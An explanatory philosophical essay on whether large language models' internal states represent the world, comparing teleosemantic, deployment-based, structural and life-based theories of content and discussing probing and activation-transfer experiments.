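Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a language model's states to have content about the world. They are unnecessary if either of the previous arguments works, because both arguments apply to models that receive only text.

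CLIP illustrates why images are not sufficient. Its developers trained it to match pictures with their captions. If someone uploads a photograph of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas with the caption "Paris", that pairing counts as correct in training. The procedure requires CLIP's states to track Paris only as far as this helps with the matching, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that those states represent Paris.

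A body is not sufficient either. In the robot system SayCan, a language model divides a spoken instruction into steps that other software carries out. Its developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the model's internal states have the same training history as before. By contrast, RT-2's developers took a model of images and text and trained it further to produce robot actions. This further training keeps some states because they help the robot act successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière, reflecting on their paper in 2026, mention newer models of this kind, such as Google's Gemini Robotics.

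Training a robot to pick up objects is the clearest case of content from training history, because an object's actual position helps determine whether the robot picks it up. But this training gives the robot's states content only about things the robot has learned to deal with. Practice in picking up a souvenir Eiffel Tower could give a state the function of tracking the souvenir, but it would do very little to give the Paris state its content.

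### Words, beliefs or the city

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, interprets the same history differently. It argues that states in pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these states toward the beliefs that people express in text and in their ratings of answers.

The way text prediction treats falsehoods gives some support to the claim about pre-training. Suppose that 30% of the texts explaining how the Eiffel Tower got its shape repeat a false story. A model that gives the false story a probability of 30% has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that gives it only 1%, because it is false, has a loss of 2.00 bits. Training therefore favours the first model, even though the second is closer to the truth. If later layers of the network use the Paris state to predict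 words, then on Millikan's theory the state's content should be whatever had to be true for those predictions to succeed, which is apparently a fact about text.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about a much simpler system. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for one word, and Mallory argues that it describes the contexts in which the word appears. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues more broadly that because developers train language models to predict tokens "from start to finish", any beliefs the models had would be about correlations between tokens.

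However, the example of the false story shows only that the model's output has to match the text. A model could produce the right 30% by combining one state that tracks the truth with another that tracks how often writers get it wrong. Training would then have kept the first state partly because it tracked the truth. So the history of pre-training doesn't show that every state is about words, though it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a particular state is about the city.

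In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, Butlin (2021) argues that pure language models cannot understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks. Butlin considers chatbots better candidates because their tasks may concern things other than language. On this view, chatbots could share people's concepts by taking part in a common language, even without perception. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think a linguistic task is a barrier, because a model might represent the world to predict words. They conclude there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

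For Butlin, the Paris state in a pure text predictor is not about the city, but a similar state in a chatbot that helps people book trains to Paris could be. For Goldstein and Levinstein, the predictor's state may already be about the city. Butlin's test is easier to apply but seems too strict, because a task can be about words while the best way of doing it depends on something other than words. Goldstein and Levinstein's view allows for this, but it requires evidence about each state, which their general point that training resembles selection doesn't supply.

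The ICML paper's claim about fine-tuning is harder to answer. The formula for the loss does not include the location of the Louvre. If the judges had preferred "Lyon", the same procedure would have rewarded it. Suppose most judges believe that Montreal is farther north than Paris, when it is about three degrees of latitude farther south. Training will then favour states that lead the model to agree with the judges. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, those states misrepresent the two cities, whereas on the rival view they correctly represent what people believe.

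The comparison with the frog favours the rival view. Judges' approval plays the role in training that food plays for the frog. A pellet that looks like a fly doesn't feed the frog, but training rewards a false answer as much as a true one if it convinces the judge. Many developers also train a separate reward model to predict the judges' preferences, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which adds another step between the chatbot and the city.

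But judges' mistakes shape a model only if it can learn to predict them. If judges are right in 950 comparisons out of 1,000 and their 50 mistakes follow no pattern, the model can't do better than to follow the truth. It does better by following the judges' beliefs only when they share a mistake, like the one about Montreal. The judges' method also matters, because if they checked an atlas before answering, the positions of the cities help explain why they approved of an answer.

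The rival argument may also give the wrong result for a child who learns geography from a teacher and gets praise for answers that the teacher believes. If the teacher is wrong about Montreal, the child ends up with a false belief about Montreal, not a true one about the teacher. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say the same of the model. But the child will also use the belief in other ways, such as choosing clothes for a trip, and these uses can go wrong no matter what the teacher thinks. A model whose answers are judged only by humans lacks that independent check.

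The history of fine-tuning probably supports different kinds of content for different states. It supports content about the world if judges checked the facts or made only scattered errors, or if success depended on something other than opinion, such as whether a program ran. If judges shared a mistake, it gives some support to content about beliefs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's contents don't match human concepts. Training might produce a "Paris" state that also covers replicas and film sets, because grouping them with the city improves prediction. By the standard of its training, such a state would not misrepresent the replica in Las Vegas, just as the frog's signal doesn't misrepresent an edible insect that is not a fly.

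### Functions that come from use

Coelho Mollo and Millière relied on theories developed for animals, and in 2026 they asked whether artificial networks need a substantially different one. A conference abstract from the same year, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes one. An etiological function is a function that something has because of its history. The abstract argues that because artificial systems are artefacts, their functions should come partly from the intentions of the people who design, deploy and use them.

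A system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function. If the Paris state helps the chatbot answer questions by carrying information about Paris, then carrying that information is its function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so.

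One objection is that nobody intends the Paris state to do anything, because engineers don't choose what the parts of a network do and often don't know. The abstract's reply is the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans could not have known this, but forming plates was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete last in the sea, as the Romans wanted.

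This proposal handles some cases better than training history does. The random duplicate of a language model would acquire functions as soon as people started using it. The iCub's network, whose connections are mostly set by hand, could represent the angle of the head because its builders made it to track that angle. According to the abstract, deployment functions also suit researchers who study the insides of AI models, since they usually want to know how the parts contribute to present tasks. That is true of much of their work, but training history can help them too. For example, knowing that judges shared a mistake about Montreal helps researchers predict where a model will go wrong.

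However, the appeal to deployment functions, like Grice's account of the bus bell, makes content depend on people's intentions, which already have content. The proposal may still be right about artefacts, but it cannot explain what the fish's cells represent, since nobody deploys a fish's brain. So if it is right, animals' neural states and artificial states get their content from different relations.

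Still, the content is less borrowed than that of the sign "%". People assign the sign its meaning directly, but they give the chatbot only a general purpose. Researchers have to discover what the Paris state contributes to that purpose, and users could be completely wrong about it, as the Romans could have been about their concrete.

The historical view also makes content depend partly on people. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide training texts and feedback, and that these people can distort those truths. Cojocariu similarly argues that a model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that people help explain how the model's states got their content, but deny that the states have content only because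 someone interprets them. Other people likewise help explain how someone who learned about uranium from a book came to have thoughts about it, but those thoughts don't have content only because someone interprets them.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, explain how even new sentences from a model could inherit their meaning from sentences that people wrote. They see a difficulty for this view in cases where a model introduces a new name for a new thing, because no earlier text used the name that way.

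The historical and deployment views differ most when people put an unchanged network to a new use. Suppose a company uses a chatbot to answer geography questions, then to simulate how ordinary people would answer a survey. The answer that Montreal is farther north than Paris is an error in the first use but may be accurate in the second. On the deployment view, the states behind the answer may have changed from representing the cities to representing what people believe about them. On the historical view, their content stays the same until someone trains the network again.

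Both views have somewhat awkward results. On the historical view, a state could keep representing something that is no longer relevant to the system's purpose. On the deployment view, if a teacher and a survey company used the same model at the same moment, identical activations could have different contents, and one could be right while the other was wrong. A defender of the deployment view can accept this by saying that an activation represents something only relative to a use. Eliasmith's formula already makes representation relative to a system, but the system would then have to include the people who use the network.

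Even on the deployment view, some new uses would leave the Paris state's content unchanged. If someone used the model to write convincing lies about Paris, the model would still need accurate information about the city to make the lies believable. The Paris state could therefore keep its function of carrying that information, and would misrepresent the city if it put the Louvre in Lyon.

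## The view that matching structure gives content, whatever the material

Someone who finds an unlabelled street plan can often work out that it shows central Paris, without knowing who drew it or why, because the river divides around two islands and the bridges and boulevards are in the right places relative to one another. According to structural theories of content, an internal state likewise represents something at least partly because the relations among the system's states mirror the relations among things in the world.

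Suppose a map shows a school, a church and a station in a line, with 2 cm between the school and the church and 3 cm between the church and the station. If the real distances are 1 km and 1.5 km, the map preserves both the order of the places and the proportions between them. In general, a set of states corresponds structurally to a set of things if there is a way f of assigning states to things such that, for every pair of things a and b,

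if a stands in relation R to b, then f(a) stands in relation S to f(b)

R and S can be different relations. In a rat's hippocampus, each "place cell" fires mostly when the rat is at a particular location. Cells for adjacent locations are strongly connected, so the strength of a connection mirrors how near two places are. In several models of route planning, the brain runs this network "offline" to find the shortest way to a goal. If someone has since blocked a passage, the cells for the places at either end will still be strongly connected, and the rat's map will be wrong.

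This kind of theory seems to support transfer to artificial systems, because structure is easy to copy in a new material. The fish's integrator cells and the iCub's network both preserve the order of the angles, although the cells use firing rate and the network uses a unit's place in a row. On a purely structural theory, the two would have the same status, whatever their histories.

The theory looks even more useful for language models that have only received text. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' replies. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't represent coconuts because it has never encountered one. A structural theorist can answer that it can represent coconuts without encountering them if the relations among its internal states mirror those among coconuts,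 palm trees and beaches.

### Matches that mean nothing

However, structural correspondences are easy to find. Any four neurons with different firing rates can be paired with any four towns along a road in 24 ways. At least one of these pairings puts the rates in the same order as the towns, but nobody would conclude from this that the neurons represent the towns.

Matches are even easier to find if we can also choose the relation. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, imagines pairing 0 °C with a height of 12 cm, 1 °C with 44 cm and 2 °C with 5 cm. The heights rise and then fall while the temperatures only rise, but we can invent a relation in which 12 "comes before" 44 and 44 "comes before" 5, and under that relation the heights preserve the order of the temperatures. If any relation is allowed, anything corresponds to anything else that has enough parts.

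In *Structural and Analog Representation* (2026), Maley argues that structural representation is the same thing as analog representation, which depends on real magnitudes and not on invented relations. An analog representation needs a magnitude that rises or falls with the magnitude it represents, down to some limit of resolution. In an ordinary thermometer, for example, the liquid is taller when the temperature is higher. A digital thermometer works differently, because "74" is just a different string of digits from "73". A greyscale photograph has several such magnitudes. The grey level of each point varies with the amount of light, and points farther left on the paper represent points farther left in the scene. According to Maley, maps work in the same way, and so does the part of the visual cortex where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. The philosopher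 Facchin disagrees that structural representations are all of one kind, and distinguishes at least four kinds that people call by that name.

If Maley is right, the material may matter more than structural theories suggest. When an ordinary computer runs an artificial network, it stores an activation of 0.74 as a string of binary digits, and no physical quantity need be greater in that string than in the string for 0.73. A chip that used voltages as activations would clearly qualify as analog. The computer qualifies only if we count the activations themselves as magnitudes. That seems reasonable, since its later calculations treat 0.74 as more than 0.73, but this justification depends on how the system uses the digits.

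Maley accepts that even a real magnitude is not enough for content. The temperature of a statue of Nikola Tesla in Maley's office probably follows the air temperature, but the statue doesn't represent it.

The standard fix is to require that the system exploit the match. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this requirement into causal sensitivity and success relevance. Causal sensitivity means that the system's processing responds to the relations among its states. Slight differences in colour among neurons might happen to mirror something, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Success relevance means that the match helps explain how the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances among the states of a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror the distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if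 the frog's brain responded to the distances among its states, the match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

Mallory makes a similar point about sensitivity in *Representation in LLMs*. A medium can vary along many dimensions, but it contains no structural representation unless computations act on the relations themselves.

The fish's cells meet both requirements. The eye muscles respond to the cells' firing rate, and the eyes stay in place only if that rate suits their position. In the iCub, motor commands shift the activity from one unit to its neighbour, so the network is sensitive to the order of the units. But the network's estimate did not steer the robot's gaze, so the match explained no success beyond the accuracy of the estimate. Balachandar and Michmizos's robot is a better candidate, because its firing rates had to match the right camera positions for it to follow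 the laser dot.

This repair gives structure a smaller role. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, says philosophers have used the idea of structural representation both to convince sceptics that some explanations of cognition really need representations and to avoid finding representations everywhere. Artiga doubts that it can serve these purposes on any interpretation. One of Artiga's examples, as Maley reports it, is the map in the visual cortex, which might exist only because that layout saves energy as the brain develops. The match would then be real and orderly, but later processing might not use it.

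### What a language model would need

Williams applies both requirements to language models that receive only text, and finds many matches. The activations of a layer with n units define a point in n-dimensional space. Words with similar meanings, such as "town" and "city", tend to produce nearby points. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared three models' activations for colour words with a standard scheme for describing how colours look, and found modest but significant agreement. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained small decoders, called probes, to read the locations of places and the dates of events from models' activations.

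These matches have a rival explanation. People's use of colour words partly reflects how colours look, so the patterns in which "turquoise" and "navy" occur may mirror the colours. A model might rely on its match with these word patterns and match the colours only as a side effect.

Williams cites a 2024 experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as evidence of causal sensitivity. When a model named Warsaw as the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector to its activations. The researchers added the same vector while the model processed other prompts, and it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases. The model therefore seems to use one relation among its activations, the step from a country to its capital, but it might not use others, such as the closeness of two colour words.

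Success relevance depends on what the model's task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people didn't hear about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming capitals but succeed at predicting text. Williams uses training history to decide which of these is the task, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, and likewise concludes that fine-tuning on human judgements can make truth part of the task. This makes the structural theory depend on history. The random duplicate of a language model would have the same structure as the original, but no training to determine which match explains its success.

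Williams proposes an experiment to find out which match a model uses. The real capitals and the patterns of words differ somewhat, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a layer's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word patterns more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Performance would mean predicting the next word for a model with only pre-training, and could mean giving true answers for a fine-tuned model.

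Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. Using a probe for latitude and longitude, they shifted two models' activations for a city's name away from the values for its real location. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Shifts toward the real location helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best. The researchers scored the answers for truth, even though neither model had been fine-tuned on human judgements. They also did not test the rival possibility that the activations match word patterns. The result therefore suggests that the models use something like a map, but it does not show whether the map is of the world or of the way people write about it.

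### Comparing systems with different units

If content depends on relations among states, two systems could share content even if they had no parts in common. The philosopher Paul Churchland developed this idea in what his critics called "state-space semantics". On this view, a state's content depends on its position among a network's possible states, and nearby states have similar contents.

In 1992 Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that we can compare two positions only if they are in the same space. Two people's spaces would be the same only if their dimensions meant the same, and deciding whether they do is just "the old semantic identity problem back again". The difficulty also arises for artificial networks, since one might have three units and another ten, with no unit in one behaving like any unit in the other.

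Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that there is no need to match the dimensions, because we can compare the distances between points instead. For example, suppose that network A has two units and network B has three, and that each receives a red, an orange and a blue sample:

| | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 6) |
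| Network B | (0, 0, 4) | (1, 2, 6) | (4, 2, 0) |

In A, one unit responds only to orange and the other only to blue, while every unit in B responds to two of the samples. Yet the distances between the samples are the same in both networks. Red and orange are 3 apart in A, and in B their activations differ by 1, 2 and 2, which gives √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3. In both networks, red and blue are 6 apart, and orange and blue are √45, or about 6.7, apart.

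Laakso and Cottrell list all the distances in each network and calculate the correlation between the two lists. Here the correlation is 1, a perfect match. Correlation ignores scale, so the match would still be perfect if all of B's activations doubled.

They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They used four kinds of input, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three encoded the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths in different ways, and the fourth gave only the sample's number in a list. For each kind of input, they trained five networks, each with three hidden units between the input and the output.

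Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same kind of input and above 0.8 between networks with different descriptions of the light. They were somewhat lower between networks that received descriptions of the light and networks that received list numbers. In another experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 3 to 10, and the average correlation among networks with the same kind of input was still 0.93. But the correlation between networks that received descriptions of the light and networks that received list numbers fell to about 0.3, probably because the training was shorter.

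The agreement between "species" is less impressive than it looks. Before any training, the correlations between the three descriptions of the light already ranged from about 0.6 to nearly 1. Laakso and Cottrell also trained every network to give the same five labels. If two networks each put all the reds at one point, all the yellows at another and so on, with the five points equally far apart, their correlation would be exactly 1 just because they had learned the same labels.

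The list was in order of colour, starting with 115 reds, so a network that received only list numbers could learn the labels from them. In the first experiment, the hidden states of such a network came to resemble those of the networks that received the light, although its input did not describe light. On Eliasmith's rule, its states would probably be about positions in the list, because they depended most closely on those positions. If so, networks can have similar geometry but different referents.

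Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's method a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answers a different question. The dimensions in Laakso and Cottrell's spaces are neural, and a position along one is a unit's level of activity. Fodor and Lepore had asked about semantic dimensions, such as nose width in a space that represents faces. Without further argument, even a perfect method of matching states across brains would not show that the matched states have the same content.

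The three-point example supports them. Three towns could be 3, 6 and 6.7 km apart, and a network that finds routes between them could have states that form the same triangle as in A and B. The distances would match perfectly, even though the network had nothing to do with colour. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by labelling each point with the sample that produced it and comparing only points with the same labels. Their comparison therefore depends partly on the causal link between the sample and the state.

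Churchland also came to rely on causal links to explain what the dimensions mean. Fodor and Lepore ask why causes shouldn't then determine the content of every state, which would make positions in the space unnecessary for determining content. Eliasmith's distinction between referent and content suggests an answer. Causal links could make a state in A and a state in B about the same red sample, while each state's distances to other states represent the sample as more like orange than blue. Matching distances would then be evidence of shared content, as long as both networks use the distances.

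Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of content is good enough for psychology. A fake diamond is similar to a real one, but someone who wants a diamond may not want the fake. Things are always similar in some particular respect, and a single correlation doesn't show which. 627 samples give 196,251 pairwise distances, so two networks could have completely different distances for one pair of shades and still have a correlation close to 1.

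The result also depends on which samples researchers choose. Suppose one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Their concepts of Nebraska may come out as similar or different depending on whether the test includes Mexican cities. This is an example of what Fodor and Lepore call the collateral information problem, which *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* discusses in connection with Laakso and Cottrell's method. The problem is serious for anyone who wants one correct measure of shared content. It matters less if we only want enough overlap for a particular purpose, because the purpose then determines which samples to include.

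### Convergence among models and brains

Researchers now make the same kind of comparison between much larger systems. The evidence for the 2024 Platonic Representation Hypothesis includes agreement between models that process images and models that process text. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues that challenges this evidence. Larger models have more activations, so they have more chances to match by accident. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared. Some local agreement remained, which they call "Aristotelian" rather than Platonic.

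The result can also depend heavily on the measure. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared the middle layers of two small language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. Centered kernel alignment, a common measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities among inputs, gave the trained models a score of about 0.01 and untrained versions with random weights about 0.8. This would suggest that training removed nearly all the similarity. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the result to a few very large activations, and cites 2025 work by Longon and colleagues on how overlapping features distort such measures. Another measure, based only on whether the two models give each input the same nearest neighbours, scored the trained models higher, at 0.18 to 0.30, compared with about 0.05 for the untrained ones.

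Cárdenas Piepereit also tested whether four language models group words by meaning. In three of the models, pairs of associated words had unusually similar activations in at least some layers. Mistral-7B was the only model in which pairs of synonyms had unusually similar activations in every layer tested. In the other three, the geometry seems to reflect which words occur together more than what they mean. This fits the rival explanation Williams describes.

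Comparisons between models and brains face similar problems. Studies of primate vision and deep networks have produced contradictory results. In 2022, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that such contradictions could arise when researchers draw the wrong conclusions about mechanisms from similar geometry. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods", with no agreement on what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

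Similar geometry is therefore mainly evidence about vehicles, since it shows that two systems arrange their states in similar ways. To show shared content, researchers would also need evidence that the matched states refer to the same things and that both systems use the relations among those states. Giving both systems the same inputs helps show that the states refer to the same things, but two language models that receive the same sentences might share only contents about text.

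### Moving a state from one model to another

In an experiment first released in August 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether one model could use another's states. He first trained a small network to translate activations from the middle layer of one model into those of another. For three pairs of models, the translated activation for a new question was closer to the receiving model's own activation for that question than to its activations for the 19 other questions in 45% to 50% of cases. Chance would give 5%.

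Next, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the receiving model only the prompt "Answer:" and replaced one of its activations with the translated activation for a question such as "What is the square of 9?" The model then generated up to 25 tokens. A trial counted as a success if the activations for this text were closer to the model's own activation for the original question than to those for the other 19 questions.

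Seven of 30 trials succeeded when Phi-3-mini received the state from Qwen2-0.5B, compared with none when the state came from an unrelated question. No trials succeeded for the two pairs in which Mistral-7B received the state, even though translation had worked just as well. So a close match between two models' activations did not guarantee that one could use the other's states.

Even in the successful trials, Phi-3-mini usually did not answer the question. Given the state for the square of 9, it wrote about the area of a triangle, and given the state for the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the vehicle crossed from one model to the other without its meaning.

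That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Wheels and legs are both things to count, so a rough content such as "how many does it have?" might have transferred while the details were lost. But a general push toward a topic would explain the text equally well, and the test cannot distinguish them because it only measures which of 20 questions the text most resembles. There were also only seven successes, and the comparison of what the texts were about was not part of the planned analysis. The evidence for shared content would be much better if the transferred state made Phi-3-mini answer "81" and a state for the square of 7 made it answer "49".

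## The view that only living systems or agents have contents of their own

Some philosophers and biologists conclude that a language model has no contents of its own because it isn't alive and doesn't want anything. On their view, its states mean something only to the people who build and use it, even when the model carries information about Paris, has a suitable training history and has states arranged like a map of the city.

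A state's content is original if the state doesn't borrow it from other states or from anyone's interpretation. The sign "%", by contrast, has derived content. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who speak of "intrinsic meaning", point out that this distinction affects what users can get wrong about a chatbot's answers. If the answers express content that the chatbot's internal states already have, users can misinterpret them, as people misinterpret one another. If the answers have only derived content, users can still get the conventions of English wrong, but the chatbot has no further content for them to misinterpret.

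### Searle and the powers of brains

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters and copies out the shapes the rules prescribe. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because a program only gives rules for handling symbols by their shape. He thought that adding a camera would not give the computer understanding, since the camera's signals would only be more symbols. He concluded that any content in the computer's states comes from its programmers and users.

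Searle allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might have original content, and so might an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that running a program could provide those powers. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of a brain to produce thoughts than to expect a simulation of lactation to produce milk.

Some simulations, however, do what the simulated system does. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives real sums, and one that simulates a thermostat can heat a real room if someone connects it to a boiler. Searle's comparison works only if content is like milk, which a simulation can't produce, rather than like sums, which it can. He never specified which causal powers of the brain matter, so an engineer can't learn from his argument what a chip would have to copy.

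The thought experiment is also about understanding. Even if nobody in the room understands Chinese, some state of the process might still represent something, and misrepresent it. Searle later addressed content directly, arguing that a state has original content only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. He gave the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns as an example of a mechanism without content. The goldfish's integrator cells contribute to that reflex, so on his view they represent nothing, even though they are living brain cells. His theory therefore implies that neither the fish's eye-position signal nor the robot's head-angle signal has original content.

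### Dennett's reply

In *Kinds of Minds*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the contrast between human and machine content. A shopping list on paper gets its content from the person who wrote it. Dennett argues that the same list in the person's memory also gets its content from elsewhere, from its role in a brain that natural selection designed, so if an outside source makes content derived, human content is derived too.

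In a 1987 thought experiment, Dennett imagined someone who wants to spend several centuries frozen in a capsule and builds a robot to look after it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots in situations the sleeper cannot foresee. Searle would say that the robot's states have only derived content, because it exists to serve the sleeper's purposes. Dennett replied that genes built people in much the same way, as vehicles for carrying the genes into the future.

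The two cases differ because the sleeper has intentions with content and genes do not. A brain therefore cannot borrow content from natural selection as a list borrows it from its writer, and human content can have an outside origin without being borrowed. But this defence of human content also supports the view that the robot has content of its own. Suppose natural selection had produced an identical robot. If its states had original content, it is hard to see how a builder's intentions could prevent the built robot from having it too.

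### Good and bad for an organism

According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary of his 2026 paper, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell wants his field to stop equating particular patterns of spikes with particular contents and look instead for relations between an organism and its surroundings that are good or bad for its continued existence. His talk in an online series listed in PhilEvents' *Representations in Minds, Brains, and AI* (2026) had the subtitle "From Pragmatic Control Signals to Semantic Representation", which suggests that control signals develop first. A bacterium may need only a signal that keeps it swimming when conditions improve, and states that describe its surroundings can come later.

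The best reason for starting a theory of content with living systems is that an organism's errors matter to the organism. A frog that swallows pellets instead of flies goes hungry. If a chatbot gives the Louvre's location as Lyon, a tourist may miss the museum, but the chatbot is no worse off.

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) formulates a similar idea mathematically. It counts information as semantic, or meaningful, only if the system needs it to maintain its own existence. To test this, we compare how well the system survives with how well it would survive if we scrambled the correlations between its states and its surroundings.

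Suppose one part of a bacterium's internal state always matches the side with more sugar, and another always matches whether the water is warm or cool. If the two values of each are equally likely, and sugar and warmth vary independently, the state carries two bits about the surroundings. Nine in ten such bacteria survive the day. Scrambling the match with sugar reduces this to five in ten, while scrambling the match with warmth makes no difference, so only the bit about sugar is semantic. Eliasmith's unused "blue" state would fail this test too. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review, describes a similar result in which noise reduced survival only above a threshold.

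The definition also gives aboutness a direction, which mutual information lacks. The bacterium and the sugar water carry the same amount of information about each other, but only the bacterium depends on that information to survive.

Contents that have little to do with survival, such as a thought about the evening star, are harder to explain. *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (2016) proposes that meaning starts with physical correlations that help an organism live and reproduce, and that brains, language and society build more complex meanings from these. This history is plausible, but it leaves most of the explanation to other theories. For example, poison and a cliff edge are both bad for an animal, so their badness cannot explain why one state is about poison and another about the cliff.

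### Material, body and stakes

The claim that content requires life could mean that it requires biological material, a body that maintains itself, or something at stake for the system. Each requirement excludes a different set of machines.

The strictest requirement is that the system be made of biological material. This would rule out chips, software and any robot made of metal and plastic, including one that repaired itself perfectly. Even Searle did not insist on it, since he allowed that Martians whose brains were made of different stuff might have intentionality. The main evidence for the requirement is that until recently every system with content was made of living cells. That reflects how content arose on Earth and is no reason to think it could not arise in something else. The arguments for multiple realizability, though contested, support the view that it could.

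A self-maintaining body keeps producing and replacing its own parts. Software has no such body, because a program does not maintain the computer that runs it. A chip does not have one either. A robot that replaced its worn wheels with factory spares would meet a loose version of the requirement, but to meet a strict version it would have to make its own parts from raw materials.

In *How Life Gets its Meaning and Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, the philosopher Kathryn Nave discusses why a body like an organism's would be so hard to build. An engineer can finish one part of a machine before making the next. The parts of an organism depend on one another all the time, so the builder would have to start with something like a primitive cell and let it develop. This is a good reason to expect few artificial organisms, but it does not show that a system without such a body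 has no content.

The requirement also would not separate natural systems from artificial ones. Biologists are trying to build synthetic cells, and *The Physics of Life* discusses them as a way to study semantic information, because researchers can program the chemical signals that one system sends to another. A synthetic cell with a self-maintaining body would still be an artefact.

The third requirement, that something be at stake, has the best argument behind it but excludes the least. It can mean that the system's survival depends on what it does. A robot that must reach its charger before its battery runs out meets this condition, and arguably so does a program that its operators will delete if it performs badly. An ordinary chip or program that keeps running however well or badly it performs does not. The requirement can also mean that success and failure feel good or bad to the system.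 That would exclude most present machines if they feel nothing, but it would probably exclude bacteria too, and it replaces a question about content with one about consciousness.

Even in the first sense, stakes do not seem necessary for error. If a robot arm trained to pick up cups miscalculates a cup's position and knocks the cup over, it has failed by the standard of its training, whether or not anything happens to the arm. With stakes, the error is also bad for the system itself.

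### Does life add anything to selection history?

Critics of the organism-based view say that it explains no more than teleosemantics, which bases content on selection history. *Naturalising Agent Causation*, a 2022 paper that Mitchell co-wrote, gives them some support. It argues that neural patterns affect behaviour "solely by virtue of what they mean" to the whole organism. To explain how, it distinguishes what triggers a response from what prepared the animal to respond that way. A shadow may trigger a mouse's flight, but the mouse flees from shadows because of its own past experience and that of its ancestors.

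A defender of teleosemantics could accept all of this and substitute "function" for "meaning". Training also sets a network up to respond in certain ways, so the argument gives no obvious reason to restrict content to organisms. *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, which traces meaning to natural selection, gives no obvious reason for this restriction either.

The criticism works less well against the 2018 definition of semantic information, which depends on what a system needs now. Swampman, Davidson's accidental duplicate of a man, has no history, but he can starve or be hit by a car, so his information about food and traffic would be semantic from the start. On a strict historical theory, he represents nothing. The two approaches also differ on a language model that will keep running whatever it answers. Its training history could give it content on a historical theory, but its information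 about Paris would not be semantic under the 2018 definition, because it doesn't need that information to survive.

This disagreement shows that the historical theory leaves open what has to persist. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in their 2026 summary of the theory, require that carrying the information helped the system to persist or reproduce. The frog clearly meets this requirement. A network in training does nothing to keep itself in existence, while an algorithm keeps or changes its weights. They could say that only the internal state needs to persist. That seems reasonable if the aim is to explain why the state is there, but it doesn't give the network anything to gain or lose by being right.

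### Agents and unity of purpose

Other philosophers think that agency matters more than life. One argument starts from Saul Kripke's view that someone who picks up a name from another speaker must intend to use it for the same thing as that speaker did. If language models have no intentions, they seem unable to refer to Paris by writing "Paris".

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey the replies. Koch argues that developers build models to continue existing usage, and that this substitutes for the intention Kripke describes. Pepp thinks mechanical repetition can be enough, and points to children, who use names competently before they could have such intentions. Borg accepts that a model's words have their ordinary meaning, through deference to the community that uses them, but denies that the model has the original content needed for agency or conscious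 understanding. All three replies concern the words a model produces, so they do not settle whether its activations have content.

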